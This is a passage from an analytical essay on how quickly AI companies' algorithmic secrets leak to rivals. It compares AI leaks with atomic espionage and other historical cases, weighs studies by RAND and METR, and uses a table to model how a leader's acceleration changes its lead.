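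Ord also considers the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this well. The Soviets had invested heavily in spy networks and could recruit from communist societies in the West, an advantage that may not recur. He still guesses that spying will work for those who try it, and suggests that a belief in open technology could lead people to leak secrets as communism once did.

Ord's range covers only how soon ideas leak, and a rival may take longer to use them. Soviet officials left the MAUD findings unused for about a year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb eight years after receiving them. Ord's conclusion that rivals would be only just behind therefore holds only if they could act on a leak at once. That is more plausible for a method that runs on computers the rival already owns than for a bomb.

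The importance of spying may also depend on what drives AI progress. If models improve mainly because developers train known designs with more chips and data, stolen ideas would not help a rival much. If progress depends on a few abstract insights, comparable to implosion in the bomb project, a spy could pass on a decisive one in a page. Even in the first case, spies could supply engineering detail, as Soviet agents did with their 10,000 pages on the bomb.

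The evidence is mixed on whether computing power or methods matter more. Mertens and colleagues estimate that computing power explains 80 to 90% of the differences between leading models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, gives more weight to methods. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Both findings can be right if new methods soon spread to every leading company.

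Leaks can also undermine controls on materials. The Western monopoly on high-grade uranium ore would have delayed the Soviet Union longer if spies had not supplied a plutonium design, because a plutonium bomb made better use of the Soviets' poor ore. Similarly, American limits on selling advanced chips to China slow China more if it also lacks the methods that save computing power.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for guarding those methods in 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in his *Situational Awareness* series, he argued that American companies would by default be years ahead in algorithms, and that keeping their secrets could be worth having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He assumed that better algorithms improve efficiency about threefold a year, so this advantage corresponds to two to four years of algorithmic progress. The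 lead in overall progress would be shorter, because computing power grows too. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimated annual growth at roughly threefold from algorithms and fivefold from training compute, or fifteenfold together. At that combined rate, a tenfold advantage is a lead of about ten months, and a hundredfold advantage is a lead of about twenty.

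Aschenbrenner thought such secrets were defensible because only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could give away their secrets in an hour's conversation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms that lost their secrets may have closed and so go unmentioned. Also, unlike AI companies, trading firms don't sell the public a product that shows what their methods can do.

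He also predicted that, without much better security, American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, when Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones by most measures based on test scores. A gap that small is consistent with his prediction but doesn't confirm it, because Chinese developers could also have found the methods themselves or relied on distillation.

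Caputo (2025) takes the opposite view in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, arguing that restricting algorithmic breakthroughs as governments restrict nuclear information "would be unlikely to work for very long". His main example is DeepSeek's R1, which followed OpenAI's o1 within months. He also worries that officials would not know which ideas to restrict and that researchers would have to register promising ones with the state.

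R1 is good evidence that a method doesn't stay exclusive for long once a company has put it in a product. It is much weaker evidence about methods that nobody outside the company has seen. DeepSeek had also already published the reinforcement learning technique it used. Caputo was writing about governments that try to restrict everyone's ideas, which is harder than a company guarding only its own.

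Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years. They say the advantage can end when a rival finds the same method or when something better replaces it. The historical lags measure only the first, but AI moves so fast that a secret may often become obsolete before anyone copies it.

### From the decision to a working model

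A copying lag has four parts, and an AI method goes through them differently from a bomb or an engine.

Rivals have to commit to building a technology before they can copy it. Every leading AI developer has already decided to build better models, so a demonstration can't save it the years that governments lost to doubt before 1945. A demonstration can still show a developer which line of research is worth experimenting on, as o1 did for reasoning models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders notice easily. But a subtle training trick may leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

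A company that uses such a trick and never mentions it gives rivals nothing to react to. IBM kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis, and its knowledge of the technique stayed exclusive for about 16 years. An AI method is unlikely to stay exclusive that long, because far more people now work on training language models than were trying to break ciphers in the 1970s. Companies also can't always hide that they have found something. Rivals know from METR's published estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, although the estimate doesn't explain how.

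Next, the rival must find a method that works. At this step an AI secret is more exposed than most of the historical ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose central idea is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The 20 experts they consulted rated human routes, such as careless talk and weak personnel checks, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest.

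Staff who change employers can carry both the explicit method and the skill to use it. Personal contact of this kind helped a great deal with the lasers that Harry Collins studied. Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness warns that a Chinese company could offer $100 million to recruit someone who knows all the secrets. But his evidence for how much leaks is mostly rumour, articles and talk at San Francisco parties. He doesn't say how many people have taken a method to a rival or how much time it saved the rival.

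A lead made of many small tricks is harder to copy than one that comes from a single idea. Suppose a company has 20 secret tricks that each cut the computing power it needs for training by 10%. Together they make its training about eight times as efficient (1 / 0.9²⁰ = 8.2). A rival that hires someone who knows five of them becomes about 1.7 times as efficient, but the company is still almost five times as efficient as the rival. If the whole advantage came from one idea, the same hire might have brought all of it. Gilli and Gilli's argument that complexity makes stealth aircraft hard to copy therefore applies to some AI secrets, though a rival may already have found many of the small tricks itself.

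AI models can also help a rival rediscover a method by proposing ideas, writing code and running tests. The evidence for this is indirect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. If AI speeds up a leader's research this much, it probably helps followers too, though they may have weaker models and fewer chips for experiments. Meanwhile, the leader looks for new secrets.

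Building the means of production, the third part of the lag, took up most of the time for the atomic bomb. An AI method usually needs no new industry, because a developer can run it on chips it already has. This is the strongest reason to expect shorter lags in AI than in weapons, but it applies only to rivals that have enough chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief without these could still sell the recipe to someone who has them.

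Ben Cottier found that the cost of computing was the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3, which supports this. A developer with few chips also takes longer to find a method, so a leak would save it more time than it would save a developer with enough chips to test many methods at once.

Finally, the rival has to produce a working model, which takes tacit skill. AI researchers speak of "taste", the ability to judge which experiments deserve scarce computing time. Someone who has it can recognise a promising result that looks like a failure, but would struggle to write down how. A rival therefore gets little of this skill from stolen documents, but most of it by hiring the researcher. Lack of skill probably causes a shorter delay than in bomb design, where new physicists needed five years to become useful, because AI researchers can test their judgement on small models in days or weeks. They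 get far less practice with the largest training runs, so experience of them is harder to replace.

Better security can lengthen several of these parts, but it also slows the company that adopts it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information so that few people know a whole method. At their highest levels of protection, researchers would work in isolated facilities and face limits on travel and communication. GCHQ waited almost four years for a practical form of public-key encryption, which suggests that the slowdown can be serious.

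Situational Awareness accepts that tighter secrecy would slow research, on the grounds that a country that works at 90% of its former speed and keeps its secrets is better off than one that loses them all at once. A 10% slowdown sets a leader back by a little over a month each year, so tighter secrecy extends the lead only if it delays rivals by more than that.

### When the leader speeds up

A six-month lag gives the leader a bigger advantage when the leader is improving faster. METR concluded that one leader, Anthropic, was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For this assessment, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and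 the use of AI.

The estimate is uncertain, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than other companies do.

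Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes some of what it knows would help its rivals. That is a reason to think its secrets have value, but it doesn't show how much time they would save a rival.

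Suppose the leader's score has been rising by 14 points a year, roughly the recent pace of the best models on Epoch's index. A follower reaches each level six months later, so it is always 7 points behind. The leader then doubles its pace to 28 points a year. The table shows how this changes the lead after one and two years, depending on what the follower does.

| What the follower does | Gap after 1 year | Lag after 1 year | Gap after 2 years | Lag after 2 years |
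|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 21 points | 9 months | 35 points | 15 months |
| Doubles its pace six months after the leader | 14 points | 6 months | 14 points | 6 months |
| Doubles its pace at the same time as the leader | 7 points | 3 months | 7 points | 3 months |

In the middle row, the lag stays at six months but the lead doubles from 7 points to 14. The leader used to take a year to gain 14 points, so a six-month lag is now worth a year of progress at the old pace. It would be worth about eight months with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and 18 months with the higher figure of 3. The follower must also double its pace to keep the lag at six months, or it ends up in the top row.

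If the follower speeds up at the same moment, the gap stays at 7 points, but the leader now covers that distance in three months. The calendar lag halves even though the follower has not closed any of the gap. A shrinking lag therefore does not prove that secrets are leaking faster.

Faster progress also shortens the lead that any one secret gives. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret that halves it once gives a lead of about eight months. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the same secret would give a lead of about four months. To keep the same lead, the leader would have to find new methods twice as fast and keep them secret too.

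Followers seem to have sped up as well, at least on tests. If a follower had been six months behind in October 2025 and kept its old pace while the leader doubled its own, it would have been more than 17 points behind on Epoch's index by July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, was 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

This comparison is rough, because Epoch's index differs from Anthropic's version and METR also examined unreleased models. Distillation may also have helped Moonshot, and Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking tests. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain if Moonshot had not sped up at all, unless Anthropic sped up much less than METR estimated.

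METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. If progress keeps accelerating, a follower that stays six months behind would fall further behind in capability. Situational Awareness argues that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly. In that case the historical lags would understate what a short-lived secret is worth, since no earlier technology sped up its own development to this extent.

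The same essay argues that a leader might need to pause for six months to make a powerful system safe. Whether it would still be ahead afterwards depends on which row of the table applies. If the leader paused after one year in the top row, its lead would shrink from 21 points to 14. In the bottom row, the follower would gain 14 points during the pause and go from 7 points behind to 7 points ahead.
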